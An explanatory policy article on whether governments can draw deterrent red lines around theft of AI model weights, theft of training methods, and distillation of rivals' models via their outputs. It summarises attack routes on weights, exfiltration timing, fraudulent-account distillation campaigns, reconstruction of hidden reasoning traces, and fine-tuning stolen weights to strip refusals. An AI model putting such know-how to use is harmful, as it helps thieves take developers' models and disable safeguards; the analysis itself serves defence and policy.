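# Drawing red lines between AI weight theft, theft of training methods and distillation

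## Weights, training methods, outputs and what a red line must do

In international politics, a red line is a limit that a state sets, openly or implicitly, with a warning that it will retaliate against anyone who crosses it. States have drawn red lines around territory, using poison gas and building nuclear weapons. The US government now wants to deter foreign companies from taking American artificial intelligence, and its first difficulty is defining what counts as taking.

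A rival can try to reproduce a company's AI model in at least three ways. It can copy the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that the model runs on. It can steal the company's training methods. Or it can question the model as any customer would, save the answers and train its own model on them, which engineers call distillation. The results may look much the same to users, and all three approaches are easily called theft. In July 2026, Semafor reported, Washington called distillation "industrial-scale" theft of intellectual property.

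The question became practical in January 2025, when OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Because the accusation concerned outputs rather than stolen weights, the American government had to decide whether a state should punish such training.

### From methods to weights to outputs

The three main inputs to modern AI are compute (the work of specialised chips), data and algorithms, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the American research institute RAND Corporation (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). A frontier model, one at or near the best anyone has built, needs a great deal of all three.

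Researchers first choose an architecture, which is the layout of the calculations the model will perform. They gather and clean text, decide in what proportions to mix it, and write the code that spreads the training over thousands of chips. The model's weights are numbers that start out random. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, the program compares the prediction with the real fragment, and each weight is shifted slightly to improve the next prediction. After an enormous number of rounds, the weights have settled into values that let the model write prose or code. In a further stage, usually much cheaper, the developer adjusts the weights again so that the model follows instructions and gives answers that people or automatic checks prefer.

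The developer then loads the weights onto servers. Customers use the model through a chat window or an API, which lets their own software send prompts and receive outputs, but they never get a copy of the weights. Many recent models also write out their working before the answer, in what is called a reasoning trace. Many developers hide the trace or show only a summary of it.

Someone who copies the weights takes the end product of all this. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) describes weights as the learnable parameters that "encode the core intelligence of an AI". Anyone with the weights file and enough chips can run the model without training anything. An intruder might get the file by breaking into the developer's network, or an employee might carry it out. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat for *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed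 with securing LLM model weights* that he probably spent almost half his time thinking about "protecting that one file". Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Nobody needs to steal the weights of these open-weight models, but the methods used to train them may still be secret.

Those methods come earlier in the process. Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished knowledge of how to train or run a model well, including training recipes, architectures, data mixtures and code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found them spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and employees' memories, and some are compact enough to be revealed in a brief conversation or by a glimpse of a screen. An engineer who changes employers takes many of them along without copying anything.

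The RAND study uses a related term, "algorithmic insights", which excludes weights, raw datasets and general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation. Someone who steals a large, expensively cleaned body of training text has therefore taken neither the weights nor, on this definition, a method, and a government red line that lists only those two would not cover the theft.

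Distillation uses a model's outputs. The developer of the student model, the one being trained, sends prompts to the teacher model, stores the replies and trains on them. The teacher's developer can see at least the traffic through its own API, but it can't see the training, which happens in the rival's data centre. Distillation is also an ordinary engineering tool, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list it among the standard techniques for making models cheaper and faster to run. A company that distils its own large model into a small one wrongs nobody, so the dispute is over distilling another company's model without its permission.

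The acts overlap a little. Access to weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them, according to the same study. Outsiders can also work out some methods from a model's answers, speed or published test scores. The RAND researchers give the idea of reasoning models as an example that was easy to notice and reverse-engineer. Still, guarding a laboratory against each act is a different job. The researchers accept that a company might reasonably protect its weights at the fourth of RAND's five security levels and its methods only at the second, if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

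### What deterrence by punishment asks for

*What Deters and Why* (Mazarr, Chan and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study for the US Army, describes two classic ways to deter people. Deterrence by denial makes an act hard or unrewarding, while deterrence by punishment threatens penalties for it. For an AI company, denial means guarding the weight file, limiting who knows the training recipe, blocking suspicious accounts and hiding reasoning traces. A red line is a form of deterrence by punishment, which is mostly the job of governments, using sanctions, criminal charges and trade restrictions.

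For a threat of punishment to work, the other side must know what the threat forbids. It must also expect to be caught, expect a response once caught, and find that response costlier than what it stood to gain. The reference article *Deterrence theory* puts the core of this as an inequality. Deterrence holds when

probability that the punishment comes × its cost > probability that the act succeeds × its benefit

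Fare dodging on a tram works the same way. If a ticket costs 3 euros, the fine is 60 euros and an inspector checks one ride in thirty, dodging costs an average of 2 euros a ride, so a passenger who cares only about money will dodge.

A state that wants to punish another for theft must first establish who did it and then decide to act, so the probability of punishment depends on both steps. In an invented example, a stolen technology is worth 100 to a rival and the attempt succeeds eight times in ten, for an expected gain of 80. The threatened penalty is a loss of 300. If the victim can prove the act half the time, and responds in half the cases it can prove, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.5 × 300, or 75. This is less than the expected gain, so the threat fails even though the penalty is three times the value of the technology.

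Doubling the penalty to 600 could weaken deterrence. If a penalty that severe would hurt the victim's own economy, the rival might expect it in only one proven case in five, and the expected penalty would drop to 60. Keeping the original penalty and raising the chance of proof from 50 to 60 per cent would deter more, because the expected penalty would rise to 90. So would a modest amount of denial, because cutting the rival's chance of success from 80 to 70 per cent would lower its expected gain to 70, below the original expected penalty of 75. The victim can only estimate these quantities, because they are all beliefs in the rival's mind.

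Several terms attach to the parts of this sum.

- **Threshold:** the test that decides whether an act counts as crossing the line. "Drive safely" is a rule; 50 kilometres an hour is a threshold, and a camera can measure it.
- **Attribution:** establishing who carried out the act and whether a state directed it, knew of it or tolerated it. Finding the driver who dented a parked car is one task, and showing that his employer sent him is another.
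- **Credibility:** how far the other side believes the response will follow. A child does not much fear losing a holiday the parents have already paid for.
- **Declaratory policy:** what a government says in public about what it will answer and how, rather like the sign in a shop window about prosecuting shoplifters.

Denial avoids some of these demands. Threats of punishment are weaker when it is hard to see who did what or when circumstances are too complicated for clear rules, but *Beyond deterrence* points out that denial does not depend on clear attribution or clear rules. It is also easier to demonstrate a defence than to convince someone that you intend to punish them. Semafor's technology editor argued in July 2026 that companies should harden their own defences against distillation because software does not stop at a border. This is a serious argument against relying on red lines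 at all, but a weaker one against having them. Most real deterrence mixes denial and punishment, as Mazarr and colleagues observe, and a threat can still be useful when a defence fails some of the time.

Mazarr and colleagues examined 39 cases since 1945 in which the United States tried to deter attacks on other countries, and found no failure in which it had been entirely clear about its interests and intentions. They rank the aggressor's motive as the most important factor, however, because a state that feels desperate may attack whatever the threat. Their study covers large conventional attacks and excludes "gray-zone campaigns", the hostile acts that stay below open war. Taking AI technology looks far more like such a campaign than like an invasion, so the finding on clarity is only suggestive here.

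A clear red line can also limit a state's choices. Mazarr and colleagues cite the American red line over Syria, which committed the United States to responses it would arguably have preferred to avoid. Perhaps for this reason, governments that announce red lines often leave the threatened consequences vague, as the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle notes in *Political 'red lines'*. A state can be exact about the forbidden act and vague about its response, or the reverse, and the two choices carry different risks.

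### One line around three acts, or around one

Copying weights usually takes a break-in or a disloyal employee. Training methods can leak in the same ways, but also through a job offer or a careless chat at a conference. Distillation may require only paid accounts and a willingness to ignore the terms of service. The harm also differs. A copied weight file is a finished model, a method is useful only to someone who can train with it, and a set of answers passes on some of the original model's abilities. The law is clearest on burglary and least clear on a customer who used answers he had paid for. Depending on the case, the evidence is in the victim's network logs, the memories of former staff, customer records, or a rival's training system that no outsider can inspect.

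If a government ignored these differences and forbade all three, it would be threatening to retaliate over acts as small as saving a few thousand answers, and no one would expect it to. Each time it failed to respond, the rival would take the whole threat less seriously, including the part that covers the weights. Uniform sanctions would also fail the strategist Thomas Schelling's condition, which Mazarr and colleagues quote, that the pain must appear "contingent on their behavior". If a company expects the same sanctions whether it distils, poaches an engineer or breaks into a data centre, the threat gives it no reason to stop at the mildest of these.

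A red line around one act has the opposite fault, since it can suggest that other acts are permitted. In 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, described in a speech a security perimeter in Asia that left out Korea. North Korea invaded the South that June. Mazarr and colleagues treat the speech as a signal that could have been read as indifference, though nobody can show that it caused the invasion. In *Red Lines and Green Lights*, the political scientist James Lebovic (2016) uses the two terms for the prohibitions and permissions that states seek for suspect nuclear programmes. A red line around weights alone could act as a green light for distillation and for hiring well-informed engineers.

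Rivals do look for such openings, at least in disputes over land. Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, a doctoral thesis at MIT, collected the land grabs since 1918 in which a state took territory and left its opponent to react. In two-thirds of them, the state targeted a grey area, such as an island between two countries or a stretch of ambiguous border. AI has many similar grey areas, such as a dataset, or a training recipe that an outsider partly guessed from a model's answers.

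Even a well-placed red line invites salami tactics, in which an adversary advances by steps that are each too small to justify the threatened response. The phrase goes back at least to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted in the late 1940s of having cut off his opponents "like slices of salami". *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, analyzes when the method works. The victim lets a step pass when retaliating would do it more harm than losing the present and future influence that retaliation might save. The aggressor does best when the step takes few resources, is hard to reverse and is easy to pass off as the work of private parties.

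Distillation fits that description closely. A company can begin with one account and a thousand prompts, then open fifty accounts, then buy access through resellers in other countries, and no single step will seem to warrant sanctions. Because private firms collect the answers, their government can say it knew nothing. Distillation also can't be reversed. A state can in principle win back a lost island, but a rival that hands over its saved answers still has the model it trained on them. The same is true of a copied weight file, and even more so of a method someone has learned. Retaliation can punish all three but recovers very little, so most of a red line's value has to come from deterrence.

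Before announcing a red line, a government therefore needs to know how much a rival would gain from stolen weights, stolen training methods and distillation, and which of these acts existing law already forbids. The gain from distillation is the hardest to judge. The government can then choose what the threshold should depend on, work out what evidence would prove a crossing, and decide on a response it would really carry out. The American threats over distillation since the DeepSeek accusation are a real attempt to draw such a line, and can be compared with these steps. They also bear on a more basic doubt, whether anyone can distinguish the three acts in practice.

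## What a rival gains from stolen weights and stolen training methods

Stolen weights give a rival one model, while stolen training methods can make every model it trains afterwards cheaper or better. Which theft is worth more depends mainly on how many chips the rival has and how long it can wait.

### A copied weight file

Someone who copies a frontier model's weights avoids the upfront cost of training it, as well as the work of collecting data and running experiments that failed. RAND's 2024 study of weight security cited training cost estimates of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

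RAND listed only two things that the thief would still need. One is the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which an engineer might infer from the structure of the file. The other is computing power to run the model. RAND put that cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), so 3,000 words of output would cost at most about two cents.

A thief still needs chips to run the stolen model. A model with 1 trillion weights, each stored in 1 byte, takes up 1 terabyte, so just holding it in memory requires eight chips with 140 gigabytes each. A small team could use the model all day on a machine of that size. A company selling access to millions of people would need vastly more chips, plus software that splits the calculation among them and manages the flow of requests.

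With that in place, the holder can do several things that no paying customer can. It can run the model without an account, a usage limit or monitoring, and the developer cannot switch the copy off. It can fine-tune the model (train it further) on examples of its own choosing, such as military documents or malicious code. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards, because a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests comes from training and is stored in the weights. The stolen copy lacks any separate filters that the developer runs on its own servers. The holder can study the weights for clues to how the developer made the model, and can record the full reasoning traces that the developer hides from customers, which makes a stolen model an excellent teacher for distillation.

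The commercial value of stolen weights fades quickly, though. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that the computing power used for frontier training grows roughly fivefold a year, and that better methods add a roughly threefold gain. Together, these increase the "effective compute" of new frontier models about fifteenfold each year, on a measure that counts better methods as if they were extra chips. A frontier model stolen on the day of its release would, a year later, have about a fifteenth of the effective compute of the newest models. Once someone publishes an open-weight model that is just as good, the stolen weights have almost no commercial value.

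The danger from misuse of a stolen model fades more slowly than the competitive advantage it gives. If a model can find flaws in a hospital's software this year, it can find the same flaws next year unless the hospital has fixed them. Governments would therefore judge the same theft differently depending on whether they worry more about competition or attacks.

### Moving a terabyte past the guards

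A connection that carries 1 gigabit (1 billion bits) a second would take about 2.2 hours to move one terabyte, which is 8 trillion bits. Storing each weight in 2 bytes instead of 1 would double that to about 4.4 hours, so an intruder could still finish overnight.

The size of the weights still helps the defender, because a terabyte transfer is easier to notice than a stolen document. The defender can also slow the transfer. For well-protected systems, RAND recommended hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. At 1 megabit a second, a terabyte would take 93 days to get out, but the model could still send roughly 20,000 words of answers every second because text is so compact.

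RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts and listed 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights, in nine groups. Some are familiar, such as exploiting unpatched software and using stolen passwords. Others include bribing staff, planting a job candidate and breaking in with weapons. In one example, the attacker needs only a $180 USB cable, which can give full remote control of a device.

The list also includes distillation, because RAND studied the theft, copying or "mimicry" of weights. That scope suits a security team, which has to worry about every way of losing a model's abilities, but it puts a customer saving the model's answers on the same list as an armed break-in.

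RAND also defined five security levels according to which attackers a system should be able to stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later extended these levels from weights to training methods.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | An added measure for protecting methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Software that detects intruders on the network |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
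| 3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disloyal employees | No personal devices or removable drives for AI research |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Shielded rooms, strict travel rules and checks at the exit |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work on protected methods, and perhaps living quarters on site |

RAND defined even level 5 only as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop such operations. For weights, level 2 already keeps every copy on servers and off laptops. Level 3 lets staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and level 4 adds a hardware limit on outgoing data.

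Outsiders can only estimate where AI companies stand on this scale. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, frontier companies are at roughly level 3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and model weights, a specialist guessed that most were just finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4, though he said none of this was public. Both estimates suggest that a determined state would have a good chance of getting in. That raises the rival's expected gain in the deterrence inequality, so deterring theft requires a stronger threat of punishment.

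Perhaps that is why security specialists have become interested in deterrence. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the most important priority. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for security companies that could profit from its recommendations. They do not list a deterrence strategy among the recommendations that are good for business, which makes this result easier to trust.

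By 2024, RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The reports it cited concerned a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both models appeared online, whereas a spy service would keep a stolen model secret.

In September 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that hackers had targeted "proprietary AI models and source code", according to CNN. The hackers did not necessarily obtain any model weights, and some of them wanted money or free computing power.

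None of these reports publicly confirms that a state has stolen a closed frontier model's weights. The lack of confirmation is weak evidence that this has never happened. Many national security experts told RAND that the victims or governments involved had never revealed the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks the experts knew about.

### How much computing a secret is worth

Methods are harder to price than a finished model. Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. If a secret technique cuts the computing needed for a given result to a third, a company with a budget of 10²⁶ FLOP can train a model that would otherwise have needed 3 × 10²⁶. The technique has a compute multiplier of three:

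effective compute = multiplier × actual compute

For a country that cannot buy enough advanced chips, learning this technique is like tripling the chips it has for training. Several smaller secrets can together have about the same effect. If one multiplies effective compute by 1.5 and two others each multiply it by 1.4, the combined gain is 1.5 × 1.4 × 1.4, or about 2.9 times, provided their benefits do not overlap.

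Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of progress cuts the computing needed by a factor of 2.8, which they round to three. On this estimate, a rival whose methods were a year behind could nearly triple the effective computing power of its chips by stealing the newer methods.

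The estimate probably overstates what a thief would gain, because it covers progress across the whole field, and much of that progress was never secret. Google researchers published the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, in 2017, and anyone could use it. Suppose published and secret work contribute equally to a year's threefold gain. Because their contributions multiply, the secret work is worth a factor of the square root of three, or about 1.7. If companies now publish less than they did in the period the estimate covers, the secret share is larger.

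An average also hides differences of scale, since a technique that saves a lot of money on a run of 10²⁶ FLOP may do little for a small one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that cheap techniques applied after the main training can greatly improve a model's abilities, which a measure of training efficiency may not capture well. A threefold yearly gain is useful as an order of magnitude for judging how serious a theft is, but it is too rough to use for calculating damages.

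The same researchers cite DeepSeek as an example of methods making up for a shortage of chips. Its V3 and R1 models matched leading American models on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. However, DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for V3 covered only the final training run, not earlier research, and analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. The researchers also count distillation among the innovations that helped. The example therefore doesn't show how much DeepSeek gained from better methods and how much from other models' outputs, which a government would need to separate.

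A thief without the chips, data and engineers to use a training recipe could still sell it to someone who has them. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some training techniques give an advantage for only weeks before someone else discovers or surpasses them, while others may remain valuable for years.

### Files, conversations and job offers

A company can lock its weights in a few servers but not its methods, because researchers need them to do their jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 routes to theft, six of which are specific to methods. The experts they consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers, and thought the central idea of the transformer could have leaked through an overheard phone call.

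Documents are also tiny compared with weights. Two thousand pages of plain text take up about 6 megabytes, which a 1-gigabit connection could carry in a twentieth of a second. The hardware limit that would delay a terabyte by three months would delay those pages by 48 seconds.

A rival can also learn many of the same things lawfully. Trade secret law generally forbids obtaining a secret improperly, so a company that finds the same technique through its own experiments may use it. Otherwise the first company to discover a technique could stop everyone else from using it without publishing it, which a patent would require. Engineers may also take their general skills to a new job, though not their old employer's confidential files. Without that freedom, they would struggle to change employers. But the new employer wants both an engineer's ordinary experience and the protected secrets they remember,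 and the two can be hard to separate.

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he began uploading confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left the company, he downloaded them to his own computer. Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* reports that prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. Their evidence at trial involved more than 2,000 pages.

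The files Ding took described the hardware and software that Google uses to train its models: its own AI chips, its systems built on other chips, a custom networking component, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Press accounts don't mention model weights or a recipe for training any particular model. The software would probably count as an algorithmic insight under Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' definition, but the chip designs probably would not, because the definition excludes computing hardware. A red line that named only weights and training methods might therefore have covered the theft of the software but not of the chip designs.

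While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company called Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document about Google's platform of ten thousand chips: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". That would have been harder than the document implied, because the files Ding took did not come with the chips.

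In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intended benefit to a foreign government. On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that, during the period in question, Ding knew or intended that his actions would help the Chinese government.

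The trade secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the usual range of zero to six months, and ordered him to pay over $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the State Department targeted businesses connected to him, and *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026) reports sanctions on five Chinese entities. The government imposed the sanctions although it had proved only the theft in court, not the link to a foreign state.

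The alleged spy affair at Nvidia, the American chip designer, is a much weaker example because nobody has publicly established that anyone obtained a secret. In November 2026 the press reported that Chinese intelligence had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, through Alice Huang, a former executive at an Nvidia customer. Nvidia's board opened an investigation but said it had no reason to believe anyone had compromised company secrets, according to NDTV Profit's *Jensen Huang Under Investigation*.

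Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November and returned later that month after President Trump pressed for his reinstatement. The Justice Department had not formally investigated him, according to people familiar with the matter cited in The Korea Times' *US Justice Dept did not open probe into Huang before reinstatement* (2026). The department's inquiries into two Nvidia customers suspected of smuggling chips to China had found no evidence that he knowingly passed on sensitive technology.

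American officials told congressional staff that they had no evidence that Beijing had directed Alice Huang to spy on Nvidia's CEO, although she had been in contact with China's spy agency. They said new information could change their assessment. The Wall Street Journal reported the briefing, but Reuters could not confirm it (The Korea Times, *US finds no evidence China directed executive to spy on Nvidia CEO*, 2026). The suspicions so far concern chips and access to an executive, not a model's weights or training methods.

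### Which loss is worse

In 2024, RAND focused on weights because they combine everything a developer has spent on data, chips and research, and because they are easier to protect than an architecture that many engineers have to know. The second reason is about ease of protection, so it does not show that losing the weights does more harm.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that same year in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that protecting algorithmic secrets was the more urgent task. In his view, laboratories were then developing the methods behind much more powerful future models and guarding them badly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues partly agree. They call some methods more strategically valuable, in certain respects, than any single model, because a company can reuse a method on each new generation. Their example is training models on human judgements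 of the models' answers, which made chatbots far more useful. A rival that stole this method before publication would not have gained a model, but could have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

The relative value of stolen weights and stolen methods changes over time. Suppose an American company and a foreign rival can each use 10²⁶ FLOP for training this year and 5 × 10²⁶ next year, and the American company's secret methods multiply its effective compute by three. The table shows the effective compute of the rival's best model, in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

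| What the rival steals | At once | After training this year | After training next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No new model | 1 | 5 |
| Weights | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Methods | No new model | 3 | 15 |

The stolen weights save the rival months of waiting, but by next year its own model has overtaken the stolen one, while the stolen methods still make its training more efficient. A poorer group with only 10²⁴ FLOP to spend on training gets the equivalent of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by using the stolen methods, a hundredth of what the stolen model would give it. A criminal gang should therefore prefer the weights, while a state with large data centres may prefer the methods unless it needs a capable model immediately.

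The main reply to Aschenbrenner's position is that know-how leaks anyway. If the rival in the table would have discovered the same methods by next year, or hired someone who knew them, its own model would reach 15 without theft. The stolen methods would have gained it only this year's improvement. Strong protection, such as travel bans and sealed-off teams, also slows research, and the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed sharply over whether the extra security was worth it. A company could reasonably decide to secure its weights and try to develop new methods faster than its old ones leak.

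This reply works best for ideas small enough to explain in a conversation. It is weaker for a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, which nobody can memorize and a rival would need a long time to rebuild. Delaying a rival matters even for a small idea. If methods improve threefold a year, a rival held back by six months stays about 1.7 times behind. The fact that ideas leak is a good reason not to threaten sanctions over every engineer who changes jobs, but it does not excuse copying a thousand confidential files.

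## What a rival gains from distillation

A company that distils another company's model uses that model's outputs to save part of the work of turning a raw model into a useful one. It still needs its own model to start from, chips to train it and engineers who know how to use the outputs. The amount of work saved depends first on what those outputs contain.

### From probabilities to grades

A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the software then picks one. (Models actually work with tokens, but whole words are easier to follow.) In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described in 2015, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. One common way to measure how far it still has to go is

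loss = sum over all words of p × ln(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a word, q is the student's, and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is zero when the two models agree completely.

Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and the text so far is "The cat slept on the". The teacher gives "sofa" a probability of 0.7, "bed" 0.2 and "roof" 0.1, while the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.085. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss. From one example, the student learns that "sofa" is likely, that "bed" is a reasonable second choice and that cats rarely sleep on roofs.

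A customer who sends the same text to the teacher sees only "sofa". He could send it a thousand times and count the replies, but he would pay for a thousand answers to learn about one word. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who helps build open models, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects) that APIs don't reveal the information this method needs.

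Large students may lose little by training without the teacher's probabilities. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested the benefit of matching those probabilities on students of four sizes. A student with 0.6 billion weights gained 4.3 points on a test of competition mathematics and 3.7 on a programming test. One with 8 billion weights lost 1 point in mathematics and gained 0.6 in programming. Leading models are far bigger than any of these students, so the trend is only weak evidence about them.

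Outsiders usually train on prompts and finished answers instead, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The student predicts each answer word by word, just as it learned to predict ordinary text, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's answers more likely. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Reuters described the project in a review of Chinese documents, which The Straits Times published in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

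A student model learns more from a reasoning trace than from an answer alone, because the trace shows how the teacher divided up the problem and checked its work. Many developers hide their traces for this reason, but hiding them gives incomplete protection. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) used a separate model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from the visible answers of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model whose traces are hidden. Compared with a student trained on the same answers alone, a student trained on the answers and the reconstructed reasoning scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 6.4 points higher on MATH-500, a harder test.

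The teacher can also act as a judge. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task several times, something scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can check a sum or run a piece of code, but scoring an essay requires something that can read it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes DeepSeek using Claude, Anthropic's model, to grade answers against a list of criteria. In such cases the teacher might send back only a number, so the rival's files would contain scores and none of the teacher's prose. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, doubts that grading helps much, because he finds it messy and says the strongest models cost too much to use this way.

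| Method | What the rival needs from the teacher | What an ordinary API account supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | A probability for every possible next word | Too little |
| Training on answers | Finished answers to chosen prompts | All of it |
| Training on reasoning | The full reasoning trace | Often only a summary, or nothing |
| Grading | Scores or comments on the student's attempts | All of it |

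A rival that can get a model's outputs may still lack permission to train on them. OpenAI's terms restrict using outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict doing so without permission, according to The Straits Times.

A newer technique transfers ability without training. *D-Skill* (2026) compares records of a strong and a weak model attempting the same tasks, and turns the lessons into written instructions for the weak one. On a spreadsheet test, the instructions closed 84 per cent of the gap between GPT-5.6 Terra and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna. A red line that defined distillation as training on another model's outputs would not cover this technique.

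### What 16 million exchanges amount to

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of getting around this restriction through resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) made further accusations, with much larger numbers.

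| Company | Exchanges alleged in February 2026 | Exchanges alleged in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count |
| Alibaba | Not accused | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not accused | Over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
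| Xiaomi | Not accused | Over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

These are Anthropic's own counts, from customer records that outsiders can't inspect. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling them chips, so its counts deserve caution, but that doesn't mean they are wrong. Adding the figures together could also count some exchanges twice. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports an earlier Anthropic figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, which overlaps with the period of the later count.

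Not every exchange is a training example. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly passed its own customers' requests to Claude, showed the customers Claude's replies and saved at least some of the exchanges. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its research software. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. The counts therefore measure how much use of Claude by these companies Anthropic detected. They set only an upper limit on how many training examples each company collected from that use.

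If each of the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, or about 0.2 per cent of the 14.8 trillion tokens of text on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. At $25 per million tokens, roughly what Anthropic charged for output from its Opus models in early 2026, the exchanges would cost $800,000, about a hundredth of the $78 million that RAND cited for training GPT-4.

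These estimates depend heavily on the assumed length of an exchange, which can be much longer when the model works through a programming task than when it answers a question. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together, which would cost about $4 million to $10 million at the same price. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain about 300 billion tokens at 2,000 each, or 1.5 trillion at 10,000 each, a tenth as much as V3's training text.

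Developers mostly use a teacher's answers in fine-tuning, which comes after pretraining, the stage when a model first learns from a vast collection of text. Fine-tuning takes far less data, so comparing these totals with a pretraining corpus understates their significance. Lambert cites Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, whose fine-tuning set held 20 billion tokens. At an assumed 2,000 tokens each, the exchanges Anthropic reported in February would exceed that set. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would supply only 1.5 per cent of it, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model.

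### How much ability reaches the student

In 2023 several research teams trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers. These models picked up its confident style more easily than its knowledge or reasoning, and many researchers concluded that imitation was mostly superficial. Training on reasoning traces has since proved more effective. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, note that later work has produced distilled models that match and sometimes surpass the models they learned from.

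Researchers often express the result as the share of the gap that the student closes:

share closed = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

Distillation can be measured by how much of the gap between student and teacher it closes. If a student scores 40 before training and 70 afterwards, and its teacher scores 80, it has closed 75 per cent of the gap. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) applied this measure to a student with under a billion weights that learned to summarise text. The student closed 92 per cent of the gap in the length of its summaries, but only 12 per cent in their faithfulness to the original. An average score would have hidden this difference. The old finding about style and substance therefore still holds for some tasks.

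Mathematics tests show larger gains. In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) trained a student with 3 billion weights on reasoning output from commercial GPT, Claude and Gemini models. Its accuracy rose from 0.76 per cent to between 52 and 55 per cent. The low starting score probably means the student often failed to answer in the required form, so some of the improvement may have come from learning that form. Even so, the student learned a good deal from summaries of commercial models' reasoning that customers can see.

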